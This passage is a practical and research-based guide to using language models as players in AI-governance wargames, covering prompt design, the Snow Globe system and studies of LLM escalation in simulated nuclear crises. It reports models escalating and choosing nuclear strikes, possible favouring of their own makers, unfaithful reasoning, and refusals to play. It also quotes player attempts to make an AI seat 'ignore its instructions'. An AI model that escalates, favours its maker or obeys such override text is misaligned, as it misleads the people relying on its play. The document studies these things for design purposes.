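The twelve people in the example exercise fill seven of its eleven seats, and the other four would be empty without language models. Even well-known organisers struggle to find players. CSIS says the best ones are often overbooked and that flying people in for a game of one to three days is expensive. People with the right expertise can be even harder to find. *Scaling Wargaming for Global Catastrophic Risks with AI*, a post from the emergency-response group Sentinel, describes an exercise on AGI whose organisers had nobody qualified to play the Chinese government and had spent about a month of working time on the rules and printouts.

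A language model can play China, but organisers who can't find an expert for that role will also struggle to find one to judge how well the model plays it.

Language models also make rehearsals quicker. In a test reported in *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*, a model finished a short tabletop exercise in under a minute, while a small group of people needs twenty minutes or more. Designers can also give an AI opponent the same instructions for ten different groups, though its moves will still vary because its output is partly random. Someone without a facilitator or group can play alone.

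When a language model plays a seat, the main loss is educational, because nobody learns what it is like to be that actor. The other players also have one fewer person to get to know during the break. For research, the problem is that models playing wargames produce data about models, as War on the Rocks puts it. If a model playing the European Commission rejects a treaty, the organisers learn something about the model and its instructions, but very little about how the real Commission would act.

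### One turn in the European Commission's seat

Suppose the example exercise has reached its third turn. Washington has merged the two American labs, and the Chinese government is looking for computing power abroad. The operator, who manages the AI-run seats, gives the model everything that a person in the seat would have:

| Input | Contents in the third turn |
|---|---|
| Role sheet | the Commission's aims, powers and limits |
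| Public state | the merged lab has 60 units of computing power, the Chinese AI company 20 |
| Private information | European data centres own 8 of the other 20 units, and the Chinese company has asked them for prices |
| Messages | Beijing offers to share its safety research, Washington wants the rental stopped, and the civil society coalition wants outside tests of the merged lab's models |
| Past moves and results | the Commission demanded the leading lab's test records in the first turn and received half of them in the second |

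The standing instruction could look like this:

> You are playing the European Commission in a fictional exercise about advanced AI. Each turn covers three months. You want the most powerful AI systems to be safe to use in Europe, and you want European companies to depend less on American ones. If these aims conflict, put safety first. You can demand information from AI companies, investigate them and restrict sales of their systems in the EU. You can't stop a European data centre from renting to a foreign customer unless national governments agree, which takes one turn. If France or Germany publicly opposes your plan, delay it or soften it. You know only what is in the material provided. If you need another fact, ask for it rather than inventing one. You may refuse other players' requests that go against your aims. List three moves you could make now, including doing nothing, with the main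 drawback of each. Then choose one and fill in the move form in at most 120 words, stating what you are doing, what you want to achieve, why it should work and whether it is secret.

The model might consider allowing the rental, trying to block it, or using it to bargain with Washington. Suppose it chooses to bargain. It writes on the form that the Commission will ask national governments to agree to a block, and will tell Washington that it will block the rental only if European testers get access to the merged lab's newest model. It lists access as the aim, and writes that the plan should work because the Americans want the rental stopped. Human players fill in the same form, so the facilitator can judge all the moves in the same way.

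Before the move counts, the operator checks that it is a single move within the Commission's powers, that it uses only what the Commission knows, and that its facts are right. Factual errors are easy to miss. When ChatGPT played Russia in the Arctic wargame run by NSI, a gamemaster looked only for obvious errors and impossibilities, and two mistakes reached the players. The AI offered Poland better terms on liquefied natural gas, which Russia doesn't sell to Poland. It also declared a "Scientific Safety Zone" under a 1974 convention on safety at sea. The Latvian defence attaché pointed out during play that the convention doesn't provide for such zones.

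A move that fails the check goes back to the model once, with the reason. If the second attempt also fails, the operator uses a *standing move* that the designer wrote in advance, such as continuing an investigation. The all-AI simulation by Ghiberdic and Zoe L allows two revisions before a company loses its turn, but the example exercise allows one because it has only two minutes for final moves and four seats to check. The operator shouldn't improve a move that is merely weak, because then a member of staff would be playing the seat.

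The sample instruction asks for alternatives because of another problem in the Arctic game. NSI asked the AI for a two- to three-sentence rationale, but the answers mostly described what a move would achieve, not why the AI preferred it. Players found it hard to interpret Russia's intentions. In the example exercise, the operator keeps the list of alternatives for the debrief. The list may not show how the model actually chose its move, since Matlin and colleagues count unfaithful reasoning among the risks of using language models in wargames.

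The AI also needs clear aims. At one point, the AI-run Russia proposed a UN conference on the Arctic environment that served no apparent Russian goal. NSI now recommends setting an objective at the start that the gamemaster can see throughout. NSI's prompt had given Russian institutions numerical weights and added, for instance, 0.1 to the defence ministry's weight if NATO used force, but these adjustments were too small to change the AI's behaviour much. A condition in plain words, such as the one about France and Germany, is easier to test.

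That condition also slows the Commission down. NSI had assumed the model would account for real-world obstacles from its general knowledge, but the AI planned as if no Russian official ever disagreed or missed a deadline. The fifteen human players, meanwhile, had half an hour each turn to reach a majority, and NATO took no joint action if they failed. An AI-run government that never has to persuade anyone has an advantage the designer may not have intended.

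### Snow Globe

Snow Globe, developed by In-Q-Tel's IQT Labs, is the best-documented system for filling seats with either people or models. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* describes the 2024 version, which has three kinds of software agent. The *control* does the facilitator's work, including adjudication. A *player* decides for one actor and can have a *persona*, a written description of its outlook. A *team* collects an answer from each of its members, and a leader combines them into one. A team can contain other teams, so a government team could be made up of ministry teams.

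The program keeps a written history of the game. On a player's turn, the model receives that history, the player's persona and the question "What action or actions do you take in response?" The designer can give a player private information by keeping a separate history for that player, which may also leave out things that others know.

A person can take over any player's job, or the control's, through a web page that shows them the text the model would have received and sends back what they type. This design is useful for any mixed exercise because a model can replace someone who has to leave early, provided each seat's information is in one place and every seat answers in the same form.

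The developers tested whether personas matter with a crisis between two invented countries, Azuristan and Crimsonia, over a disputed province. A "dove" was to avoid war at all costs, while a "hawk" was to pursue a national goal even if it meant starting one. Each combination ran 20 times, with a single move covering a year:

| Azuristan | Crimsonia | Runs with armed conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Dove | Dove | 1 of 20 |
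| Dove | Hawk | 4 of 20 |
| Hawk | Hawk | 14 of 20 |

The rise from 4 to 14 is unlikely to be luck. The difference between 1 and 4 is less convincing, because two identical set-ups with five conflicts in total would differ by at least that much about a third of the time. The result shows that a model can follow a blunt instruction about war. Designers need models that can do this, but most real role sheets are subtler.

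By December 2025, when Brennan and colleagues described the multi-player version, In-Q-Tel and the CIA were using Snow Globe to study how intelligence officers work with AI. In their first joint game, held in April 2025, six people developed a response to a geopolitical scenario. Each chose an AI assistant from six personas, including a pacifist, an aggressor, and a tactician focused on immediate problems. The assistants explained the scenario, found facts, compared options and helped with drafting, while the people talked to each other and made decisions. In other games, the team has tried personas based on historical foreign leaders, drawing on sources such as Wikipedia. But the April game offers little evidence about AI-run seats because it tested AI only as advisers.

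The players rated the experience 4.25 out of 5 on average, and three-quarters said their assistant had suggested a course of action they hadn't considered. Probably only four of the six players answered the survey, since three-quarters of six isn't a whole number.

A playtest before that game used Mistral 7B, a model small enough to run on a gaming laptop, and players got frustrated when it couldn't look up current events as they expected. The team had also tried to tailor an assistant to each player, but the assistants turned out surprisingly alike and often favoured diplomacy even when their personas didn't. For the April game, the team switched to the much larger GPT-4o, wrote a user guide with sample prompts and offered the six contrasting personas. Long answers still seemed to put people off, even when the content was useful.

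IQT Labs archived its public copy of the Snow Globe code on 18 March 2026, so people can still read and copy it, but the lab no longer updates it there. A designer who wants to use Snow Globe should have someone on staff who can maintain it.

### The AI Futures online version and other mixed systems

The AI Futures Project has planned an online version of its exercise in which one person plays a role and language models can play the other characters, so that nobody has to facilitate. *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame*, a call for a developer from around mid-2025, sets an eventual goal of millions of players. The team expected the online game to look and feel very different from the in-person one but teach similar things. One commenter urged the team to allow any mix of people and models from the start, because designing for one human would involve decisions that are hard to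 undo. As of December 2026, the project doesn't appear to have released the online version.

Johns Hopkins APL's *Generative AI Wargaming Promises to Accelerate Mission Analysis* (2025) describes a military wargame with two allied players and one enemy, any of whom can be a human or a model. An established military simulation calculates the effects of their decisions. The laboratory has set up a new scenario in under two weeks, and hopes to cut the time needed to plan and run a wargame from months to a few days. But Kevin Mather, who leads the project, told AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, that building AI adversaries was complex and needed a lot of staff. AI governance also has no equivalent simulation for calculating the effects of a treaty or a merger.

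Smaller systems use models more narrowly. *AgentBnB* (2025) is a browser version of the cybersecurity exercise *Backdoors & Breaches*, with AI agents and an assistant that draws on teaching material. Sentinel's tool grim runs in the messaging app Telegram. People play themselves in a catastrophe and type what they do. One model then proposes outcomes and gives each a weight, and another turns the result into a story. The models play the rest of the world, but no particular actor. *Scaling Wargaming for Global Catastrophic Risks with AI* suggests adding expert agents for important people and institutions, which would be closer to AI-run seats.

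### Which seats to give to a model

People should play the seats whose choices the exercise is meant to study. If a ministry wants to know when officials would shut down a data centre, officials have to make that decision. People should also play the seats where it matters most that a human learns from the exercise, which in the example are the governments and labs.

Among the remaining actors, those with a well-documented record are the best candidates. The European Commission publishes its laws, decisions and speeches, so a model's training data probably includes many examples of how it argues, and the staff can check a move against them. A government that depends on one leader's private judgement is harder for a model to play. In the Arctic game, experts noticed that the AI never used the personal back channels between heads of state that Russia has used in past crises. NSI concluded that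 its prompt, which also left out Russian military intelligence, should have modelled Russia as a regime rather than an institution.

The four AI-run seats in the example exercise are unequal by this standard:

| Seat | Public record | Main risk | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | laws, decisions, speeches | inventing legal powers | a list of powers on the role sheet |
| Trade union federation | demands, strikes, agreements | giving in too easily | one demand it may not drop |
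| Chip manufacturer | accounts, investment plans | deciding the game by cutting off a customer | the facilitator must approve any cut-off |
| Chinese AI company | products and papers, little about internal decisions | guesswork about Beijing's influence | the Chinese government's players can overrule it |

The Chinese AI company is the weakest choice. If a thirteenth person turns up, they should get that seat.

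In the example exercise, a person, not a language model, plays the AI character. Developers train models to be helpful, harmless and honest, and Matlin and colleagues warn that this can make it harder for models to play an adversary without those qualities. A model that draws the power-seeker card might behave like the guardian, and the players would learn that power-seeking AI is easy to live with. Another reason to use a person is that the AI character does much of its work by talking to people across a table.

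### A lab's model playing that lab

A model's maker may also have a stake in the scenario. In the simulation by Ghiberdic and Zoe L, where the models play their own makers, Claude improved its score most, relative to where it started. It may have played well, but part of the score came from panels of Claude, GPT and Gemini that judged the moves, so three of the four players' models were also judges. DeepSeek's model, the only player not on the panels, kept acting against the values on its sheet by becoming more transparent and more democratic, and the creators aren't sure why. A language model supplied most of the values on the sheets, so DeepSeek's sheet may have been inaccurate.

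None of this shows that a model favours its maker. But an executive whose company loses a negotiation to a rival's model will reasonably ask whether it does, and the organisers need an answer. They can choose a model from a company that has no counterpart in the scenario, or at least no staff among the players. If that is impossible, they can rehearse the seat with models from two companies and compare their moves. If one consistently makes its own maker look responsible and the other doesn't, a person should play the seat.

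### Separate memories, short messages and refusals

One model can play all four AI-run seats if each has a separate conversation. If the union's private strike plan and the chip manufacturer's sales figures are in the same conversation, each seat's moves may be influenced by the other's information, even if the model is instructed to ignore it. To test for leaks, the operator can give each seat a made-up codename for a secret project and search the other seats' output for it.

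Running each seat in a separate conversation doesn't make the players different, as the similar assistants in Snow Globe suggest. The four model players may argue in the same tone and propose the same compromise. Giving them sharply different aims helps, and so does using models from two companies, though the operator then has two systems to manage.

The operator should also build a fresh set of inputs for each turn instead of continuing one long conversation, because Matlin and colleagues report that models struggle to stay coherent over long texts. The risk is that the new inputs will leave out an earlier promise. If the Commission told the coalition in the first turn that it would insist on outside tests, the inputs for the third turn have to include that statement.

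Messages need a limit so that the operator has time to check them. If each of the seven seats with human players wrote once to every AI-run seat, the operator would have 28 replies to check in the eight minutes of private negotiation, or about 17 seconds for each. The example exercise allows each human-played seat two messages to AI-run seats per turn. Each AI-run seat may also send one message of its own, so that it does more than reply. The operator then has at most 18 messages to check, with about 27 seconds for each, which is enough to read 60 words. Ghiberdic and Zoe L give their AI companies 500 tokens a turn, somewhat under 400 words, but no operator has to read those messages before they go out.

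Some players will try to talk to the software instead of the actor it plays, for example by telling the Commission to ignore its instructions and sign. The operator returns such messages unanswered. Models also tend to agree with whoever is talking to them, so a deal with an AI-run seat counts only when it appears in a move that has passed the check.

A model may also refuse to play, especially when a move involves a cyberattack or theft, such as the Chinese company stealing a rival's model. The instruction should ask for the decision, the people involved and the money spent, and never for technical steps, which the facilitator doesn't need. If the model still refuses, the operator uses a standing move. It is harder to notice when a model plays its actor too mildly, for example by having the company offer a research partnership every turn. To catch this, the designer can write down the most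 aggressive move the real actor might plausibly make, then check in rehearsal that the model will make it when the situation calls for it.

### What to tell the players, and what to tell the model

Players should know from the briefing which seats are AI-run. Officials who learn afterwards that they spent an hour trying to win over a language model may distrust the rest of the session. Matlin and colleagues, who reviewed 100 studies of AI in wargames, found that people in online matches often played against AI without being explicitly told. A card on the table can give the actor's name, the words "played by a language model" and the operator's name.

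Telling players which seats are AI-run changes how they behave, since some will take an AI-run Commission less seriously than a human one. If a research design depends on players not knowing, the organisers can ask them to consent to a session in which some seats may be AI-run, and reveal which ones in the debrief.

The organisers also have to protect what players write, because a message to the Commission can reveal what a serving official would offer in a real negotiation. Chat logs can also help identify a player. From the logs of the April game, Brennan and colleagues could tell that one player had much more experience with prompts than the rest, and that only this player asked the assistant for its sources. In a group of six, the player's colleagues could probably guess who it was.

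The example exercise sends the model only written moves, messages and the state of the game, not recordings or notes of what people say in the room. It identifies players by seat rather than by name. Before the session, the organisers tell participants which company runs the model, how long it keeps the text and whether it may use the text for training. They also say which staff can read the logs and when they will delete them.

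A government that can't accept this can have the organisers run a model on their own computer, as Snow Globe allows. In 2024, that meant using Mistral 7B, which tended to favour diplomacy. Much better models can now be run locally, but the organisers should rehearse with the one they will use in the exercise, since a seat that works well on a large online model may fail on a smaller local one.

### Rehearsing with all-AI runs

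In an all-AI run, models play all eleven seats. The purpose is to find faults in the materials, such as a role sheet with nothing to do in the fourth turn. The designer shouldn't adjust the balance until the models reach a preferred ending, because people may play quite differently. For the example exercise, the rehearsals go as follows:

1. The operator tests each AI-run seat alone with ten awkward messages. They include a request beyond its powers, a question about another seat's secret and an order to ignore its instructions.
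2. Models play the whole exercise once, and the designer reads every message and move. Most of the contradictions between role sheets should show up here.
3. Models play it 20 more times. At 18 moves a turn, that is 1,800 moves, too many to read closely. The note-taker counts refusals, failed checks, moves that aren't on the facilitator's list of odds, and turns in which a seat affected nobody. A fault that occurs in one run out of ten has a 73% chance of staying hidden in three runs, but only a 12% chance in 20.
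4. The designer changes one thing, such as the leading lab's head start, and repeats the 20 runs. Only large differences deserve attention, for the same reason that 1 conflict against 4 proved little in Snow Globe.
5. A model from a second company plays five runs. If a problem disappears, it probably came from the first model and not from the scenario.
6. The staff and a few volunteers play two turns in the human seats, in real time, with models in the other four. All-AI runs can't test the timetable, because models read a role sheet in seconds and never have to look for the person they want to talk to.
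7. The operator records the exact model version and all the instructions, and changes neither before the session. The staff also print the standing moves for each AI-run seat, in case the internet connection fails.

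## How language-model players behave compared with people

Rehearsals can show that an AI player follows its instructions, but not that it acts as a person in the same role would. Most of the evidence on how the two compare comes from simulated military crises, because researchers worried that governments would use language models to advise on war. A designer who wants a model to play a regulator or a trade union has to judge how much of that evidence applies.

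### Two experiments from 2024

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had one language model at a time play all eight invented countries over 14 simulated days. Each day, a country could take up to three actions from a list of 27, ranging from trade deals to a nuclear attack, and send messages to the others. A separate model described the consequences. The team tested five models in three opening situations (an invasion, a cyberattack and a neutral start) and ran each combination ten times.

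All five models escalated at the start, and none significantly de-escalated over the two weeks. In runs with a neutral start, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from about 10 to 26, on a scale that gave a nuclear strike 60 points and a peace initiative −2. The models kept building up their countries' armies even though they could choose to disarm. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 used them in about one action in 500 in runs with a neutral start. GPT-4-Base used them in about 7% of its actions, and ended one justification with "We have it! Let's use it." This model is a version of GPT-4 without the later training that makes a chatbot helpful and harmless.

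No people played this game, so it can't show that models escalate more than people do. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with people. In its game, 214 national security experts in 48 teams advised the American president during a confrontation with Chinese vessels near the Taiwan Strait. Three OpenAI models then played the same game 80 times in each set-up, with one model playing all six members of a team.

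The game offered 21 possible actions over two moves. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of them about as often as the human experts did, compared with ten for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o, so the newer models behaved less like the experts by this measure. All three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let an AI weapon do the targeting.

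Models chose more aggressive actions when they first wrote out the team's discussion than when they stated the team's decision directly. This brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the experts' choices but tended to make GPT-4o more aggressive than the experts. Telling an AI player to "discuss the options first" may therefore change which actions it chooses, as well as how it explains them.

### Payne's nuclear crises

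In 2026, Payne published a study of simulated two-player nuclear crises using the newer models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models led two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the early Cold War, through 21 games and 329 turns. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement.

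Models used tactical nuclear weapons in all but one of the games (95%). In the exception, GPT-5.2 played against itself for 40 turns, and neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. Eight of the 30 options were concessions, and no model chose one, even when losing. The mildest move any model made was to return all forces to their positions before the crisis, which accounted for about 7% of choices.

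GPT-5.2 changed most between open-ended games and games with a deadline. It lost all four of its open-ended games because the other models learned to predict its restraint and exploited it. It won six of its eight games with a deadline, sometimes by suddenly attacking an opponent that predicted restraint. Claude won all six of its open-ended games but only two of six with a deadline. Payne cautions that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, such as a plot to overthrow the government, so the deadline may not be the only cause of these differences.

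The rules also gave the models little reason to concede. The side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory, and a side with enough territory won outright. The scenario texts included warnings that backing down would drive away allies, or that whoever struck first would probably survive. A model that refused to make concessions was therefore partly playing to win. Semafor's *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (2026) adds that Payne didn't use the companies' top-tier models. No people played, so there is no human rate to compare with the 95%.

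### Text, goals or menus

A smaller experiment produced much calmer games. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) had AI players lead Red and Blue, two nuclear powers with a long-standing border dispute. The players set their own aims and could make any move. They staged nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players avoided war again, this time without demonstrations. Finally, the researchers told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

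League and Dawson of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory suspect that escalation comes from the goals a game assigns. But they ran each version only a few times. Their game also differed from Payne's in at least two ways, since it assigned no goals at first and had no menu of options, and they don't know which difference mattered.

*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) attributes models' difficulty de-escalating to the text they learn from. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and few authors have written about how to end a nuclear war early or accept a defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, while their private doubts rarely reach the training data. Jacquelyn Schneider, who worked on both 2024 experiments, also suspects the training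 data, but The Decoder reports that she told Politico nobody really knows why models seem to understand escalation and not de-escalation.

To separate these explanations, League and Dawson propose keeping one model and one scenario fixed while varying the goals and the format of the moves. That gives four versions of the game, and each explanation predicts a different pattern of escalation:

| Main cause | Own goals, free moves | Own goals, menu | Assigned goals, free moves | Assigned goals, menu |
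|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | high | high | high | high |
| Assigned goals | low | low | high | high |
| Menus | low | high | low | high |

The researchers estimate that a few hundred runs would be enough. If escalation were high in all four versions, they would still need other models to separate the effect of the original text from that of later training. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) varies other parts of a game's structure, namely the number of players, whether they can communicate and whether the game has a fixed end.

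Earlier results offer some evidence that assigned goals make language-model players more aggressive. In the Snow Globe test, which had no menu of actions, the hawks, who had a national goal to pursue, fought each other far more often than the doves did. Lamparth and colleagues found something similar by accident. Adding a list of presidential priorities to their briefing made GPT-3.5 fire on Chinese vessels more often, even though the list included avoiding escalation as well as protecting American service members and the ships.

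Fixed menus of options probably matter less, at least for how violent the choices are. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put 151 written scenarios about nuclear policy to eight models, each scenario with a fixed list of answers. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of the questions, models picked it in 19% of answers about crises, mostly to combine the listed options or attach conditions to them. In Payne's games, the menu offered plenty of concessions, but no player chose any of them.

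Training must play some part, because models behave differently in the same game. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), nine models received the same history of nine escalating rounds and decided only the tenth. Some recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. Only the language changed, so the goal and the menu of actions can't explain the difference. The later training seems to hold models back, judging by GPT-4-Base, which didn't have it. Payne suspects that this training gave GPT-5.2 a high threshold for violence that a deadline could overcome.

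### Whether models keep to their roles

There is no point in including a model as a player if the role sheet doesn't change what it does. Lamparth and colleagues tested extreme roles by describing everyone on a team as a strict pacifist, or everyone as an aggressive sociopath. These descriptions made no significant difference to the actions of any of the three models.

The hawks and doves in Snow Globe, by contrast, behaved very differently from each other. One likely reason is that Snow Globe gave each player goals, while Lamparth and colleagues had one model imitate six people at once and described their personalities. The role sheets in the example exercise also give goals. The model playing the European Commission can act on "If these aims conflict, put safety first", but it might not be able to act on "you are a cautious institution".

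Models also draw on information about real actors from their training data. Jensen and colleagues kept their crisis scenarios the same and changed only the country the model was advising. On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers for North Korea and 10% for the United States. In a sample the researchers read closely, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its policy of never using nuclear weapons first. This helps if the real actor's record is a good guide to how it would act in the exercise. An invented lab has no record, so its role sheet has to supply all the background.

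A model can keep its own habits even when it is assigned a character. Payne gave one leader a cautious, intellectual character and the other a dramatic, unpredictable one, and each model kept its distinctive style whichever leader it played. Payne takes this as reassurance that the Cold War setting didn't dictate the results. It also warns designers that changing the model may affect how a role is played more than rewriting the character does.

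### Whether their choices vary as much as people's

Jensen and colleagues asked each model every question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the crisis questions. The figure ranged from 25% for DeepSeek's model to 72% for Gemini. For about a quarter of the crisis questions, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The researchers had no human answers for comparison, so people might be more or less consistent.

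But twenty answers from one model aren't like answers from twenty people. People differ from each other in lasting ways, so a minister who is cautious in the first turn will probably be cautious in the third. Lamparth and colleagues measured something close to this by checking how well a team's first move predicted its second:

| Players | Aggressive again after an aggressive first move | Aggressive after a de-escalatory first move | Gap |
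|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 94% | 65% | 29 points |
| GPT-4 | 99% | 73% | 26 points |
| GPT-3.5 | 98% | 85% | 13 points |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 86% | 14 points |

A calm first move predicted what would follow about as well for GPT-4 as for the experts, but much less well for the other two models. The margins of error are wide (the experts' 65% could be anything from 50% to 78%), but the table suggests that consistency between turns is worth checking. If a player's character changes at random from one turn to the next, the other players can't learn what to expect from it.

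Models can also all be biased in the same direction. League and Dawson compare a biased model to a butcher's scale with a thumb on it, which gives the wrong weight however often you use it. In their Napoleonic wargames, the AI playing France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game, apparently because France did so in real life. An AI playing the Commission might similarly open the same investigation in every run because the real Commission did.

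### Whether they give in too easily

The evidence on how readily models give way to others is mixed. In conversation, they can be far too agreeable. In a study by Lamparth and colleagues, the team members that models simulated made short statements, rarely disagreed and kept up what the researchers call a "farcical harmony". GPT-4 and GPT-4o wrote better discussions than GPT-3.5.

Models can be stubborn in their recorded moves. The models in Payne's games never made a concession, and they backed down only a quarter of the time after an opponent's nuclear threat or strike. When Jensen and colleagues asked whether a country should cooperate with an arms control agreement, the models refused in 41% to 72% of their answers. Some of those refusals came from the yes-or-no format. When "None of the above" was available, models chose it in 14 of 24 answers on arms control, and all 14 proposed conditional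 cooperation. The exercise should therefore let AI players accept a treaty with conditions.

In the open-ended games, GPT-5.2 also gave way without agreeing to any concession. It recognised that its opponents were exploiting its restraint, then held back again. A player representing a trade union could fail in the same way by repeating its demand in every message but never calling a strike. The operator has to check what players do as well as what they agree to.

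In a mixed exercise, a person will spend eight minutes trying to talk a model into a bad deal. None of these experiments included that situation, so it needs a separate test.

### From nuclear crises to labs and regulators

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) reports the comparison closest to an AI governance exercise. Six models received the same briefings and options as groups of MBA students in four simulations. Three were about international tensions over Taiwan, the Arctic and the Middle East. The fourth was about a wildfire in the United States, and its roles included Amazon, the American Red Cross and government agencies. Models and students agreed most often about the wildfire and least often about the Arctic.

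The wildfire result is only weak evidence that models can stand in for people in seats such as companies and charities, because that simulation had only one round and agreement was higher in first rounds anyway. Across the simulations, the models matched the students' choices 25% to 54% of the time in the first round and 16% to 33% in the second, when players had to respond to events. Each decision had three to six options, so choosing at random would have matched 17% to 33% of the time, about as often as the models did in the second round. The study also seems to have had only one student group per actor, and another group might have chosen differently.

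The models' stated reasons for their choices were mostly stability, cooperation and reducing risk, with little about how to beat an opponent. A model playing a company may therefore negotiate as an international organisation would, with more emphasis on cooperation than on gaining an advantage.

How often a model launches a nuclear attack is almost useless for predicting how often it would ban a product or call a strike, so a designer who wants to know how a model handles an AI treaty has to ask it about one. A model's behaviour can change even between closely related subjects. Claude was among the least forceful of the eight models in the nuclear crises that Jensen and colleagues wrote, but it refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven.

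The sensitivity to instructions probably does carry over, since it concerns how models respond to prompts, not what they know about weapons. A model playing a union may behave quite differently if told to "win binding protection for workers" than if told that the union "wants" such protection. Deadlines pose a similar risk. The example exercise has a known last turn, so an AI player that has been patient for four turns could suddenly gamble in the fifth.

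Panda and Reddie's argument about training text on nuclear strategy may also apply to AI governance. Labs publish their safety commitments but not the internal arguments that preceded them, and campaign groups publish their demands but not what they would settle for. If the argument is right, a model playing a lab may repeat the lab's public positions, and one playing a campaign group may not compromise when the real group would. None of these experiments tested this.

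### What twenty runs can show

Suppose a designer wants to know whether a model escalates more than people do. If people escalate in six of 20 runs of a scenario (30%) and the model escalates in 12 of 20 (60%), the model has escalated twice as often, a difference of 30 percentage points.

The usual way to express the uncertainty is a 95% interval, a range calculated so that it would contain the true difference in about 95 out of 100 such experiments. The standard error of the difference is

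√(0.3 × 0.7 / 20 + 0.6 × 0.4 / 20) = 0.15

or 15 points. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side, so it runs from about 1 to 59 points. The model might escalate hardly more often than people, or almost three times as often.

Even this makes the result look stronger than it is, because the formula is only approximate for small samples. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples better, gives an 11% probability of a gap at least this large if people and the model really escalated equally often. Most researchers wouldn't count that as a finding. With samples of this size, a test can barely detect a doubling in the rate of escalation and will usually miss a smaller difference.

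Running the model more often has limited benefit. With 1,000 model runs and still only 20 human runs, the interval is about 10 to 50 points, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the human runs. With 80 runs of each, it is 15 to 45 points, but even 20 human runs of the example exercise would need 240 players, more than almost any organiser can find.

### Checks a designer can afford

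Comparing people with a model on a single decision takes much less time than comparing them over a whole exercise. The designer can give 20 people who have worked in or with the Commission the material for the Commission's seat in the third turn, when a Chinese company wants to rent European computing power. Each person spends ten minutes choosing whether to allow the rental, block it or bargain with Washington, and writes a one-sentence reason. This takes less than three and a half hours of volunteers' time. The model answers the same question 20 times, in a new conversation each time.

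With 20 answers each from people and the model, only large differences are meaningful, but those are the ones that would spoil a session. If the people split ten, six and four between the three options while the model chooses to bargain 19 times, the model's answers vary too little. The designer can then write two or three versions of the role sheet, based on the reasons people gave, and pick one at random before the session. The model should keep that version throughout so that the other players can learn how its character behaves.

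If a designer can't recruit 20 experts, two or three can read a shuffled mix of model and human moves and mark any that the real actor would never make. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) uses historical records instead of volunteers, comparing eight models' actions in a dispute over Greenland with real territorial disputes since 1945. A designer could do the same on a small scale with past strikes or competition cases, but would need to change the names and details first, or the model may recite what happened.

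The operator can also change one line of the instruction at a time and see whether the decision changes:

| Change | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| swap the order of the seat's two aims | the moves stay the same, so the role sheet has little effect |
| replace "you want" with "you must achieve" | the seat becomes much more aggressive |
| add "this is the last turn" | the seat abandons its earlier policy |
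| ask for a decision without listing alternatives first | the seat chooses a different policy |

Asking for twenty answers to each of these four variants, for each of the four AI-run seats, produces 320 short answers, which a model can write in minutes. If the last turn causes trouble, the operator can leave the number of turns out of the model's instructions.

To test whether the union player gives in to pressure, a staff member plays a rival and makes the same unreasonable request five times without offering anything new. The union player should still hold its main demand at the end, both in its messages and in its next move. The rival then offers a deal that meets the union's stated aims. The union player should accept it, because rejecting a good offer is as much of a problem as accepting a bad one.

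Simple changes can make a model player escalate less. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of Rivera and colleagues' experiment with a small model, running each version ten times. Asking the model to think privately about ways to de-escalate before it acted reduced the average escalation score by 57%, and making its output less random reduced it by 48%. But they didn't measure whether the countries achieved their goals, and escalating less doesn't necessarily make a player more realistic.

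A designer who keeps adjusting the instruction until the model's answers match those of the 20 volunteers has shown only that the model can match them on that question. The designer should also compare the model's answers with the volunteers' on a second decision that wasn't used to adjust the instruction. If they don't match, the facilitator can play the role instead of the model.

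## Debriefing, recording and judging the results

When the last turn of an exercise ends, no player knows the whole story. The Chinese players don't know whether anyone noticed their attempted theft, the president doesn't know what the AI wanted, and only the operator has read the options that the European Commission's model rejected. Players find these things out in the debrief, for which the example exercise sets aside 45 minutes:

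| Minutes | Step |
|---|---|
| 0–6 | Final statements, then leaving role |
| 6–14 | Reconstructing events |
| 14–24 | Revealing secrets and hidden goals |
| 24–33 | Finding what would have changed the outcome |
| 33–40 | Separating lessons about the world from effects of the rules |
| 40–45 | Recording commitments |

Each player first says, still in role, what they would do in the following three months, and the operator reads out the answers from the AI-run seats. At 20 seconds each, the eleven statements take under four minutes. The players then put away their name cards, change chairs and start referring to the roles in the third person, as "the president" instead of "you". This can feel artificial, but it helps when someone has just spent two hours lying to a colleague as part of the game. Before any discussion, everyone writes down which decision they think mattered most, because otherwise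 the first confident speaker will probably settle the question for the group.

To reconstruct events, the note-taker reads out the main developments of each turn, and players say what they believed at the time. Secrets from the game have to stay hidden until this is done, because once players hear that the AI was a power-seeker, many will wrongly remember having suspected it all along.

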